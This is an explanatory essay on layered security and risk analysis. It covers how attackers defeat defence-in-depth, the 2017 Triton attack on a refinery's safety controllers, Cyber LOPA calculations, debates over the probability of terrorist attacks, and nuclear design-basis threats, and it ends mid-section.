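An opponent can beat barriers one at a time only if whatever beats the first still works after the opponent adds what is needed for the second. Keys to two locks meet this condition. A disguise that fools a guard may contain enough metal to set off the detector behind him, and then the opponent has to solve both problems together. If the opponent can see the results of only some barriers, the number of tries falls between these two cases. With three barriers that each let through one try in 100, an opponent who can see when the first is beaten but gets only a joint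 result for the other two needs about 100 + 10,000 tries.

A fourth barrier raises the number of tries from a million to 100 million if the opponent can't test the barriers separately, but adds only 100 tries if the opponent can. Getting past the 13 passwords on the root servers likewise takes only 13 times as much effort as getting past one, because the opponent can tell when each server has opened.

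Defenders can hide which layer blocked an attempt by giving every blocked attempt the same response after the same delay. This doesn't help much if the opponent can buy the same products and practise on them in private.

### Waiting for the right moment

Layers also vary in strength from day to day. Staff take them out of service for repairs and bypass them during start-up. A detector may miss more when it is overloaded, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest rating detectors separately under heavy and light network traffic.

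Suppose each of two layers is down one day in 20, independently of the other. A fault that arrives on a random day has a one in 400 chance of arriving when both are down. An opponent who can see the state of the layers can wait for such a day, which takes 400 days on average, and then get through both.

The wait is much shorter if the opponent can get past one layer and stay there until a chance comes to get past the next. Farnam (2021), in *Modeling risk analysis of a layered commercial solution for a classified program*, calls such an opponent a patient attacker. The first layer takes about 20 days and the second another 20, and the two outages never have to coincide. As with separate testing, the waits add instead of multiplying as the defender expected.

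If an opponent chooses when to attack, the relevant failure probability for a layer is its highest at any time, not its average. That probability is 1 for any layer that staff sometimes switch off.

### Many weak layers or one strong one

Security engineers call the use of several layers defence in depth. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), Oscar Delaney questions whether it is always a good idea. He argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each, so a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. He says that no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a government's hackers, and that one highly secure layer would be better.

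Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers do not see a trade-off. They add a second barrier because the first will sometimes fail, which does not justify making either one weak. Delaney answered that budgets are limited, so money for a second layer has to be taken from something else.

Delaney's argument holds up if we consider only the share of attempts stopped. Ten layers that each stop a capable opponent one time in ten would together stop 65% of attempts if they were independent, but only 10% if whatever beats one layer beats them all. A single layer that stops 90% is better in either case, provided that it does stop 90%. Delaney concedes that this is hard to confirm, because people are bad at proving that real systems are safe, and carefully checked software can still contain a flaw that nobody has found. If a single layer has such a flaw, no other layer can stop an opponent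 who exploits it.

Delaney also lists other benefits of weak layers, which include delaying an attacker, using up the attacker's resources and warning the defender. Warnings could greatly improve the protection from the three barriers that an opponent could beat in 300 tries by testing them separately. If each failed try carries a 1% chance that the defenders notice and shut the opponent out for good, the opponent gets past each barrier only about half the time, and past all three about one time in eight. With ten such barriers the figure is about one in 1,000, so each layer again multiplies the protection. But someone must respond to the warnings, and the gain disappears if the opponent can return under another name or practise on a copy.

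Layers also help when they demand different skills. Someone who can pick a lock may not know how to forge a pass. Learning how or finding an accomplice takes time, and an accomplice might talk. Ten layers that can all be beaten with the same skill don't create these obstacles. Delaney makes a related point about defenders, who can use a wider range of people and resources when they work on several layers.

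An extra layer can also weaken the ones already there. Roger Johnston, who led the vulnerability assessment team at Argonne National Laboratory, gives examples in the ASIS article *Lessons for Layering*. One manufacturer added a second anti-counterfeiting tag, which confused retailers so much that they stopped checking either tag. A trucking company fitted GPS trackers, and its drivers became careless. One truck was left unlocked with the keys in the ignition. Another company took a door key away from the guard who always carried it and put it in a cabinet that was easy to force open, along with the keys to other sensitive areas.

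Software layers can interfere with each other too. Sullivan and Locasto, in *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, ran two antivirus products on the same computer and gave them standard test files. Running them together caused protection to fail in about a quarter of the tests. These were small trials of one pairing, so the rate may not apply to other products.

Johnston still thinks layers are often useful, partly because they slow people down at the entrance and give guards time to notice suspicious behaviour. If managers can't name the specific vulnerability a new layer is meant to address, he treats that as a warning sign.

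## The 2017 attack on a Saudi plant's safety system, and a revised layer calculation

In 2017 intruders loaded malware, which security researchers named Triton, onto the safety controllers of an oil refinery in Saudi Arabia. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for the American research organisation MITRE, calls Triton the first publicly reported malware aimed at a safety instrumented system.

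The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, did the same job as the shut-off system on the petrol tank. They covered the refinery's burners and sulphur recovery equipment, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, which summarises the US charges. If they had failed to act when needed, the plant could have exploded or released toxic gas. Hart Energy repeats earlier reports that the site was the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea, but Jeffries and colleagues treat the owner's name as unconfirmed.

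### From the office network to the safety controllers

US prosecutors date the break-in to May 2017. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated it, thinks the intruders were on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Both accounts may be right, because an indictment covers only what prosecutors expect to prove.

The intruders moved from the office network to a server that stored the plant's operating records. From there, they used stolen passwords to reach a control-system engineering workstation that was also connected to the safety controllers. A LOPA study probably would not have mentioned any of these computers, because none of them protects people from fire.

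The last physical obstacle was the controllers' key switches. Staff had left some of them in the programming position, possibly without meaning any harm. The intruders chose those controllers, so the switches were already in bypass when the attack reached them.

In June the intruders installed an early version of the malware on one controller. Within minutes the safety system detected a fault and shut the refinery down. The people who normally supported the safety system did not recognise the shutdown as an attack, and the refinery restarted with the intruders still on its network. In August they installed a version tailored to that model of controller. It copied itself to other controllers within hours, before the safety system shut the refinery down again. This time the company called in security specialists, who found the malware. The refinery was out of operation for "several days" according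 to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), and for over a week according to HM Treasury's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022).

A bug in the malware exposed the attack. The FBI explains in *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a warning to industry, that the bug caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and that the plant then automatically went into a safe state. The British security consultant StJohn-Green writes in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* that the controllers' triple-redundancy check, which is meant to catch equipment faults, detected the anomaly. The check caught the attack because the malware behaved like faulty equipment, so malware without the bug might have passed. Jeffries and colleagues say that researchers have since confirmed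 in test environments what the malware can do.

After the first shutdown, the intruders learned that their code did not work and came back with a better version while the company was still looking for an equipment fault. Anyone used to false trips could have made the same mistake.

Several weeks after the second shutdown, the intruders broke into a file server to find out how the company had responded to it. Dark Reading suggests they wanted to make recovery harder the next time. Between February and July 2018, they also researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*.

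In 2018 Mandiant attributed the malware to a Russian government laboratory, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. OFAC (2020), the US Treasury's sanctions office, blocked the institute's property on 23 October 2020. A federal grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and the Department of Justice unsealed the charges on 24 March 2022. The charges are allegations, and no court had tested them when the department announced them.

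Britain sanctioned the institute on the same day. HM Treasury cites evidence that the shutdown was inadvertent, and that the institute was trying to cause "a highly dangerous physical consequence" by disabling the safety systems. StJohn-Green infers a similar aim from how much time and skill an attack on a safety system takes. He thinks an adversary would make that effort only as a means to something larger, such as a major accident. But he also says that some hostile groups prepare such capabilities for possible later use, and the public evidence about Triton does not show whether anyone had chosen a date.

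### Two layers joined by a data link

The petrol tank's shut-off system was given its 0.01 because it had its own sensor, controller and valve. StJohn-Green uses a similar tank to show that this separation does little to stop an attacker. To make the tank overflow, a disgruntled employee would have to defeat both the control system and the safety system, which StJohn-Green thinks would be relatively simple for someone who knew the equipment and had access to it. Someone in another country can get the same access through a network.

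Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, revise the layer calculation to include this. They accept that plants generally keep the two systems' hardware apart, as IEC 61511 strongly recommends, so physical failures are close to independent. But the systems often exchange data, because each has instruments that the other cannot read. An attacker can therefore reach the safety system through the control system, which the safety system trusts, as well as directly. An attacker who has taken over the safety system may also be able to reach the control system through the same link.

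In the worked example, a direct attack succeeds against the control system with probability 0.033 and against the safety system with probability 0.003. Without a link, the probability that an attacker compromises both would be the product, about 0.0001. With the link it is about 0.0023, or 23 times higher, although neither system is easier to attack directly.

### The reactor example

The example is a chemical reactor that might overflow and kill two or more people. Tantawy and colleagues built a test version of its control system at Qatar University, with a simulator in place of the chemical process. The target is one overflow in a million years.

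The first calculation is ordinary LOPA, which leaves out the chance that an attack defeats the safety system. Three ordinary causes each occur once in ten years. The plant's protections against them are its control system, a dike around the reactor, operators who can shut a valve by hand and, for two of the causes, a safety procedure. The control system also breaks down once in ten years, leaving only the dike and the operators. The last initiating event is an attack, which occurs once a century. Multiplying each event's frequency by the failure probabilities of the protections against it, then adding the results, gives 0.000113 overflows a year, nearly all from breakdowns of the control system. That is 113 times the target, so the plant needs a safety system with a risk reduction factor of at least 113.

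Adding security failures makes the requirement stricter. If *a* is the chance that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds, and *b* is the chance that an attacker who already holds the control system can get from there into the safety system, then, leaving out some very small terms,

largest allowed hardware failure probability ≈ (1 − 149*a* − 7.6*b*) ÷ 117

| Direct attack on the safety system (*a*) | Attack through the control system (*b*) | Risk reduction factor needed |
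|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 113 |
| 0 | 0 | 117 |
| 0.003 | 0 | about 210 |
| 0.003 | 0.0426 | about 500 |
| 0.004 | 0.0426 | about 1,400 |
| Above about 0.0046 | 0.0426 | None is enough |
| Above about 0.0067 | 0 | None is enough |

Even a perfectly secure safety system needs a factor of 117, because an attacker can still disable the control system, and ordinary faults then reach the safety system more often. Tantawy and colleagues chose the fourth row as their design point. The third, fifth and sixth rows apply their formula to other values.

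The "1" in the formula is the total accident frequency that the company will accept. At the design point, direct attacks use up 45 per cent of it and attacks through the control system another 32 per cent. Hardware failures must stay within the remaining 23 per cent, so the hardware has to be more than four times as reliable as before. If attacks use up the whole allowance, the company will miss the target even if the hardware never fails.

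The route through the control system accounts for a large share of the total, given how unlikely it is. The attacker must first take the control system and then cross the link, with a probability of 0.033 × 0.0426, or about 0.0014. But an attacker who succeeds holds both systems, and losing both would make the reactor overflow about twice as often as losing only the safety system.

Hardware and security requirements can also conflict during design. In the paper's example, engineers design a safety system with a risk reduction factor of 600, above their target of 500. A security assessment of the finished design then puts the chance of a direct attack at 0.004 instead of 0.003, and the chance of crossing the link at 0.03. This raises the required factor to about 650, so the design fails. The engineers can add redundant equipment or make the system harder to attack, but they have to repeat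 both assessments after either change.

Tantawy and colleagues describe their probabilities as illustrative. They based them on their own attempts to break into the test installation and on a public database of software flaws, and most of the inputs are round numbers such as 0.1 and 0.5. The calculation also has a structural problem. At the design point, only about 3 per cent of the overflows it attributes to security failures begin with an attack. The rest begin with an ordinary fault that happens to occur while an attacker has the safety system disabled. Such an accident is possible, but an attacker who controlled both systems and wanted an overflow could cause one without waiting for a fault.

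The example also assumes that operators stop nine in ten of the overflows that attackers cause, as they do with other overflows. An attacker in the control system might be able to feed operators false readings, and US prosecutors allege that Triton's makers designed it to let the refinery's systems run unsafely while appearing normal. If operators stop none of the overflows that attackers cause and every other figure stays the same, the two attack routes take up more than 99 per cent of the allowance, leaving almost nothing for hardware failure. The factor of 500 therefore depends on operators noticing overflows that attackers may be trying to hide.

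### The routes that nobody drew

Tantawy and colleagues get their attack probabilities from attack trees. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. The analyst gives each step a chance of success and combines these chances up the tree, much as a fault tree combines the chances that components will break.

StJohn-Green objects to treating the two as equivalent, because nobody can show that an attack tree is complete. It is limited by what the people who drew it could imagine and how well they knew the system's details. A fault tree describes the plant as built, but an attacker can add to the plant, such as by plugging in a device that opens a wireless connection. Attackers can also combine actions that a safety study would hardly consider together. He gives the example of commanding pumps to set up oscillations while the sensors give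 false readings.

An omitted route can only make the estimate too low. In the reactor example, suppose the analysts missed one direct route into the safety system that works one time in 500. The true chance of a direct attack would be about 0.005 instead of 0.003, which is too high for any hardware to meet the target. The analysts would still conclude that a factor of 500 was enough.

StJohn-Green's other objection is that exposure to an attack can change suddenly. When someone discovers a software flaw, every plant with the affected equipment immediately becomes more exposed, although nothing in the plants has changed. Companies can share failure records for relief valves, but security specialists often keep software flaws secret until the manufacturer has a fix, so an analyst may have no record to consult.

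The Triton malware, for example, used a previously unknown flaw in the controllers, which Schneider Electric corrected in a version released in June 2018. An honest estimate of the chance of a direct attack, made at the start of 2017, would have left that flaw out. The right figure was much higher for intruders who knew about the flaw and had found a controller in the programming position. The reactor calculation is sensitive to such errors, since raising the chance of a direct attack from 0.003 to 0.004 nearly triples the reliability that the hardware needs.

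Tantawy and colleagues partly agree, conceding that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack, and they suggest testing how much the answer depends on that guess. Security specialists dispute whether such probabilities mean anything, but the formula is useful even to someone who distrusts every input, because it gives the level of security the plant would need for its LOPA result to be true. If an owner can't make a credible case that direct attacks on the safety system succeed less than about once in 150 attempts, they have no basis for claiming that the plant meets its target, however many sensors they buy.

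Completely closing the route through the control system would reduce the required factor from about 500 to about 210. Adding a mechanical safeguard that no network can reach, and that fails one time in ten, would reduce it to about 13 if the safeguard is independent of everything else.

### What the standards ask for

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a security risk assessment of the safety system to the existing hazard analysis. StJohn-Green points out that the edition did not define what the assessment should include or when a company should repeat it. The International Society of Automation gives more detailed advice in ISA TR84.00.09, a technical report on cybersecurity for safety instrumented systems. As a technical report, it does not impose requirements of its own.

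StJohn-Green thinks the timing of reassessment matters most. A company that reassesses at fixed intervals may be relying on an assessment that a newly discovered flaw has already made worthless. He wants companies to have staff who can recognise when an assessment no longer holds and then review the plant's defences straight away.

In a paper developed from a 2019 conference talk, he concluded that engineers had no codes of practice or detailed procedures for what to do differently when a safety system uses networked digital equipment. He wrote that industry still had to work out several methods, including how to treat security flaws in LOPA. Tantawy and colleagues also described companies assessing safety and security separately. StJohn-Green says that in many organisations the safety and security departments have no common manager below the board, and that by the time a disagreement reaches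 the board, it is much too late to change the design.

Their aims can also conflict. Encrypting commands to a safety system makes them harder to forge, but the encryption can fail and block a genuine command. StJohn-Green would have engineers settle such trade-offs in the design, as they already do with cost and ease of use. He is sceptical of adding security afterwards as a separate shell around a system already certified as safe. No shell is perfect, so the system inside must also be able to detect an intruder and recover, and adding that ability means changing the certified system.

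Outsiders can't easily tell how far practice had caught up by 2026, because plants have good reason not to publish their security weaknesses and a company can meet the requirement for an assessment without producing a good one. The clearest public signs are a few years old. After Triton, at least one manufacturer advised customers not to leave safety systems permanently connected to the control network. In March 2022, the FBI said that older controllers with the flaw were still in use and that attackers could design something similar for other makers' equipment. It was still advising plants to put safety systems on isolated networks, audit the physical keys and set an alarm to sound whenever a controller is in the programming position.

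## Can a deliberate attack be given a probability?

The reactor calculation began with an attack once a century, a figure that Tantawy and colleagues admitted nobody could estimate accurately. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government needed figures like that for the whole country. It merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had to divide its money among ports, power grids, vaccines and much else. Congress urged the department to consult the national laboratories, and they proposed methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors, according to Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Several of the department's methods used this formula:

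risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts a particular attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The formula has the same structure as LOPA, but the initiating event is an attack instead of a stuck gauge. The department also sorted chemical plants into tiers by risk.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that scores of this kind can lead the government to spend its money badly. One objection is that multiplying the factors ignores any correlation between them. Suppose the guards at one site are away one day in ten, and attacks always succeed on those days and never on others. At a second site, 30% of attacks succeed on any day. If the sites are equally valuable and attackers are equally likely to choose either, the formula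 makes the second site three times as risky. But attackers who watch the first site and strike only when the guards are away will always succeed there, which makes it more than three times as risky as the second.

The formula also scores each target separately. A high score does not show how much risk a given sum of money would remove, or how to divide a budget among targets.

### The bioterrorism assessment

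In 2006 the department finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents. The model followed an attack through 18 stages, from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and agent, to the resulting illness and deaths. Experts gave a probability for each branch, including those that represented the attackers' decisions.

The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), the Council's committee objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms. It wrote that, for problems this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also reported that the method contained mathematical errors and used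 disease models that needed data nobody had. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the committee used the 2001 attacks to illustrate the problem. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aircraft, and that multiplying those probabilities would have made the threat look insignificant.

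The analogy is only partly fair, because a small probability multiplied by thousands of deaths can be a correct expected loss. But attackers choose a target and a weapon that suit each other. An analyst who treats those choices as independent gets too low a probability, as the British storage company did when it split the arrival of an overfull ethanol ship into small steps. Experts can avoid this by estimating each probability given all the earlier choices, which the committee called a daunting task.

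### The defence of probabilities

DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review and rejected its main conclusion. It argued that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities, so the numbers already allowed for an intelligent enemy. It said one committee member had agreed at a meeting that an analyst could do this. The department admitted one mathematical mistake but said it had not affected the results. It also reported that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, but this is weak support because the department ran both analyses.

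In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) made the theoretical case for giving attacks a probability. As Brown and Cox quote them, they assumed that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and engineering. On this view, a probability describes what the analyst knows, so the attacker's behaviour need not be random. Someone who follows a group's purchases and recruitment has evidence about what it will do, and a probability states how strong that evidence is. A government that buys one vaccine instead of another has already guessed which it will need, even if it refuses to state a probability.

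Both sides had interests in the outcome. Bennett had managed the bioterrorism assessment, and Ezell had helped survey experts for the department's reply. Brown had sat on the committee and helped design a model it proposed as a replacement.

### What the attacker knows and the analyst doesn't

Brown and Cox answered that an attack depends on the attacker's information, so even unbiased and well-trained experts can give misleading probabilities.

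The attacker's information may include the analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too difficult, the third attack is the one that happens, so any ranking will be wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, any ranking will be right, even one made at random.

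The department could prevent this by keeping its analysis secret, so the main example doesn't rely on a leak. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defence, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000.

| Defence | Expected lives saved if the attacker can't research the plans | Expected lives saved if the attacker can find out whether B will work |
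|---|---|---|
| Against B only | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Against both, more lightly | 480,000 | 576,000 |

An attacker who can't research the plans chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. An attacker who can find out in advance that B will fail switches to A, which that defender has left open. The experts' 30% and 60% are correct in both columns, but the best defence depends on whether the attacker can check the plans in advance, which the defender may not know.

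Brown and Cox therefore recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows. In this example, the probability of attack A could be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the attacker's research. The defender then picks the defence whose worst result across the list is least bad, a method called robust optimisation.

Measured by harm, better-informed attackers are more dangerous in their own figures, although they also suggest that such attackers may be less of a threat because they drop plans that would fail. An attacker who can research both plans attacks only 72% of the time but always succeeds, while one who can research neither always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time.

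Past attacks can mislead an analyst as well. Brown and Cox invented these records for two types of attack:

| Who attacked | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Elite and ordinary members both succeed more often with B. A looks effective in the top row only because elite members carried out most of the attacks that used it. A defender who has only that row would strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushed the group towards B, both kinds of member would succeed about twice as often.

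These examples show that an analyst can't rely on a single probability of attack fixed before choosing a defence. They don't rule out a separate probability for each defence, such as one chance of attack A if the defender protects only B and another if the defender protects both. Ezell and colleagues' view of probability allows that, and Brown and Cox themselves want analysts to model the attacker's decision. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the probability of an attack can change when the defence does.

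The Council later took a middle position. The National Academies' *The Path Forward*, a chapter of a second review, recommended keeping the three terms but writing risk as a function of them, not necessarily their product. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also found that, except for natural disasters, none of the department's methods was yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

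### Two plants and one budget

For example, suppose a successful attack would cost a company 100 at plant A or 60 at plant B. Spending the whole security budget at one plant would cut the loss there to 10, and spending part of it would reduce the loss proportionally. An analyst expects one attack, with a probability of 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B.

| How the company spends the budget | Expected loss if the analyst is right | Loss if the attacker sees the defences and picks the worse target |
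|---|---|---|
| All on A | 20 | 60 |
| All on B | 82 | 100 |
| 64% on A, 36% on B | 42 | 42 |

If the probabilities are fixed, the company should spend everything on A, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. But an attacker who notices this will attack B, and the company will lose 60. If the company splits the budget about 64 to 36, the loss is about 42 whichever plant is attacked, and no other split has a lower worst case.

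If the analyst was right, the split more than doubles the loss, from 20 to 42. If some attackers respond to defences and the rest follow the analyst's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the split is the better choice only when the chance of meeting a responsive attacker is above about 55%. The company still has to make a judgement about its attacker, but a much simpler one, which is whether that chance is above or below 55%.

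### Modelling the attacker's choice

*Defender-attacker-defender optimisation* finds the split by working backwards from the attack. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, describes three stages. The defender makes large investments that an attacker can see, the attacker picks the most damaging attack against them, and the defender limits the damage with what the earlier investments provided. An analyst solves the last stage for every combination of defence and attack, finds the attacker's best choice against each defence, and then selects the defence that makes that choice least damaging. Brown and two colleagues adapted the method from models that the US military used to plan its own attacks. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox's 2008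 article also recommended models of this kind, but with only the first two stages.

The last stage can change the best investment. Suppose the company has a foam team that can reach plant B in time, but not plant A, and cuts any loss at B by 14. The company can then move money to A, and the best split becomes about 74 to 26, with a loss of 33 at either plant.

Hiding the team from the attacker helps further, because the company can then split the budget 65 to 35 so that B looks slightly more damaging than A, at 42.5 against 41.5. The attacker hits B and causes a loss of only 28.5. The chapter likewise advises secrecy when the defender's ability to limit damage would change which attack is worst.

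The model's main weakness is its assumption that the attacker knows which attack does the most damage. DHS considered this unrealistic for biological weapons, where the outcome depends on many complex steps that even the US government can't always predict. It wanted models to use the damage terrorists expect to cause, but admitted that the data for this did not exist. The committee replied that the assumption errs on the safe side, because a defender who minimises deaths will suffer fewer than calculated if the attacker wants something else. That holds for the total loss, but a defender who plans for an enemy with this knowledge may still spend heavily against attacks that nobody would manage to carry out.

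The model also covers only the attacks on its list. The committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers, to find what the analysts have overlooked.

*Game theory* assumes that each side considers what the other might do before choosing. It suits cases where the attacker can't see the defences. Suppose the company must spend its whole budget on one plant and can keep the choice secret. If it always chose A, the attacker would work that out and hit B, so the company should choose at random, with a 64% chance of defending A. The attacker's best reply is also random, hitting A 36% of the time and B 64%. The expected loss is 42 again.

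The calculation now produces the attack probabilities, as the committee wanted, and they nearly reverse the analyst's 0.8 and 0.2. The attacker usually attacks the less valuable plant because the company usually guards the more valuable one.

These results require *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows the other's options and aims, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. A real attacker may overrate plant A or have no interest in money. One of the committee's models partly allows for error by solving the game many times with randomly varied losses and counting how often each choice comes out best, so a threat nearly as bad as the worst still appears in the results. But the version in the review could not yet plan a whole budget, and the committee did not know how long it would take to run on realistic problems.

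Defense can also be split among several players who don't cooperate. In the committee's account, the bag that carried the bomb onto Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 entered the airline network in Malta. Nobody inspected it again at Frankfurt or London, because staff at each airport assumed that staff in Malta had checked it. If each airline expects the others to be careless, none may find it worthwhile to pay for better checks, even though all would be safer if everyone paid.

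David Banks, who had served on the Council's committee, set out *adversarial risk analysis* with David Rios Insua and Jesus Rios in 2009. The method drops the assumption of common knowledge. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. The analyst takes the defender's side and assigns probabilities to the attacker's unknown aims and beliefs. For each possible defence, the analyst repeatedly draws an attacker at random from those probabilities and works out what that attacker would do. The share of attackers who choose each target is the estimated probability of an attack on that target under that defence. The defender then picks the defence with the lowest expected loss.

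Suppose the company thinks the attacker may value plant A for its fame. It considers three equally likely types of attacker, who count each unit of damage at A as worth 1, 1.5 or 2 units at B. If the company puts 75% of the budget into A, the remaining losses are 32.5 at A and 47.5 at B. The attacker who cares only about damage hits B, while the other two value the damage at A at about 49 and 65, so they hit A. The probability of an attack on A is two-thirds, and the expected loss is 37.5, which is lower than 42. If the company spent everything on A, all three attackers would hit B and the probability of an attack on A would fall to zero.

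The improvement depends on the guesses about how much attackers value fame. If the attacker cares only about damage, the company loses 47.5 instead of 42. Moving one more per cent of the budget to A makes the middle attacker switch to B and raises the expected loss to about 42.5. The jump is so sharp only because the model has three attackers instead of a smooth range, but results can depend heavily on such assumptions, and there may be too few attacks to check them against. If the attacker is also guessing what the defender will do, the analyst has to model those guesses too, and decide how many levels of guessing to include.

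Ezell and colleagues could fairly point out that expert judgement is needed again. But the experts now judge what the attacker wants and knows, and the attack probability changes with the defence.

### When frequencies do work

Insurers can price burglary cover from past claims even though burglars choose their targets, looking for open windows and avoiding barking dogs. This works because thousands of burglars choose among many homes, and no single decision affects the total much. If 10,000 burglaries a year happen independently in a city, the total typically varies by only about 100 from year to year. Real totals vary more because burglars respond to the same seasons and prices for stolen goods, but the totals are still predictable enough for an insurer.

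Card fraud also has the advantage of quick feedback. When a bank tightens its checks on online payments and thieves move to telephone orders, the new losses soon show up in its records, and it can revise its estimates. Estimates for an attack that comes once a decade on average can't be revised this quickly. If those attacks happen independently, more than a third of ten-year records will contain none.

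Even for common crimes, a frequency applies only to the defences in place when it was measured. If homes with alarms suffer half as many burglaries as homes without them, some of the difference may come from burglars choosing the unprotected homes instead. Fitting an alarm in every home would then prevent fewer burglaries than the comparison suggests.

Some critics of US security spending think terrorism is also measurable in this way. An article in Slate argues that decades of data exist on how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do, and that insurers already risk their own money on such estimates. In *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces a similar argument. It compares deaths from terrorism with deaths from home appliances, which kill about 200 people a year in the United States. Terrorist killings in the United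 States and Canada would have to increase 35-fold to reach an annual risk of one in 100,000, the level at which established conventions start to treat a risk as unacceptable.

Such figures help in deciding how much to spend on terrorism compared with other dangers. They are less useful for deciding which plant to guard, because the total can stay steady while attackers move from one target to another. The total may also be low partly because of existing security. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* gives terrorists' ability to adapt and the lack of a rich historical record as two main reasons why risk analysis developed more slowly in homeland security than in insurance. Insurers have not carried the whole risk of terrorism themselves, because the US government agreed to share their losses under a 2002 law.

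Past losses can also stop being a good guide to future card fraud. If thieves found a flaw shared by every payment terminal, thousands of them could exploit it in the same week.

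## How security engineers design and rate protection

The regulator of a nuclear power station describes an attacker's numbers, skills and tools, and the owner has to show that the station could defeat that attacker. Engineers call this description a design-basis threat. The owner can't build up a record of past attacks, as an insurer does with burglaries. The regulator avoids the dispute over attack probabilities by deciding which attacker the station must be able to defeat, instead of estimating how likely an attack is.

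### Choosing the attacker

In a 2021 guide, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that a government authority make this decision. The authority starts with intelligence about real groups, removes those that lack the means or the wish to attack, and sorts the rest into a few types. Each type must combine features that could really occur together, rather than the worst features of every group. The authority must also ignore the site's existing defences. If it left out a group because the current fence would stop them, no listed threat would require a fence, and the owner could later take it down.

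The authority then adjusts the result for policy reasons. Caution and concern for public confidence tend to make the stated attacker stronger, while weighing costs against benefits can make it weaker. The authority also sets the level of attacker capability above which the state, not the owner, is mainly responsible for protection. The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat Helps Strengthen Physical Protection Systems* presents this as an advantage, because protection can be effective "without being overdesigned".

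The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has included such threats in its rules since 1979 and requires plants to defend against them "with high assurance". For sabotage, the public version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* lists well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, help from an insider, automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attack. It doesn't give the number of attackers. The IAEA advises governments to protect these statements as sensitive information.

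The NRC's design basis threat doesn't mention aircraft either. When the NRC updated it, World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that it covered attacks from land, water and the internet "but not air". A private guard force can hardly stop an airliner, so it makes sense to leave that to the state. But if the state fails, a reactor may still have to withstand the crash. The NRC covers this in a separate aircraft assessment rule, and in December 2025 it proposed letting that rule expire, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

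A plant that can defeat the stated attacker meets the requirement, but this doesn't show whether it could defeat a slightly larger group. For new plants, the IAEA suggests considering a stronger attacker than current intelligence indicates, because building in the extra protection may cost less than adding it later.

### Detect, delay and respond

Suppose an intruder who crosses a site's fence needs another 300 seconds to reach and sabotage the target. A sensor on the fence detects nine intruders in ten, and guards arrive 240 seconds after an alarm, so they have a minute to spare. A second sensor, on an inner door, also detects nine in ten. But an intruder at that door needs only 180 more seconds, so guards alerted only by the second sensor arrive a minute too late.

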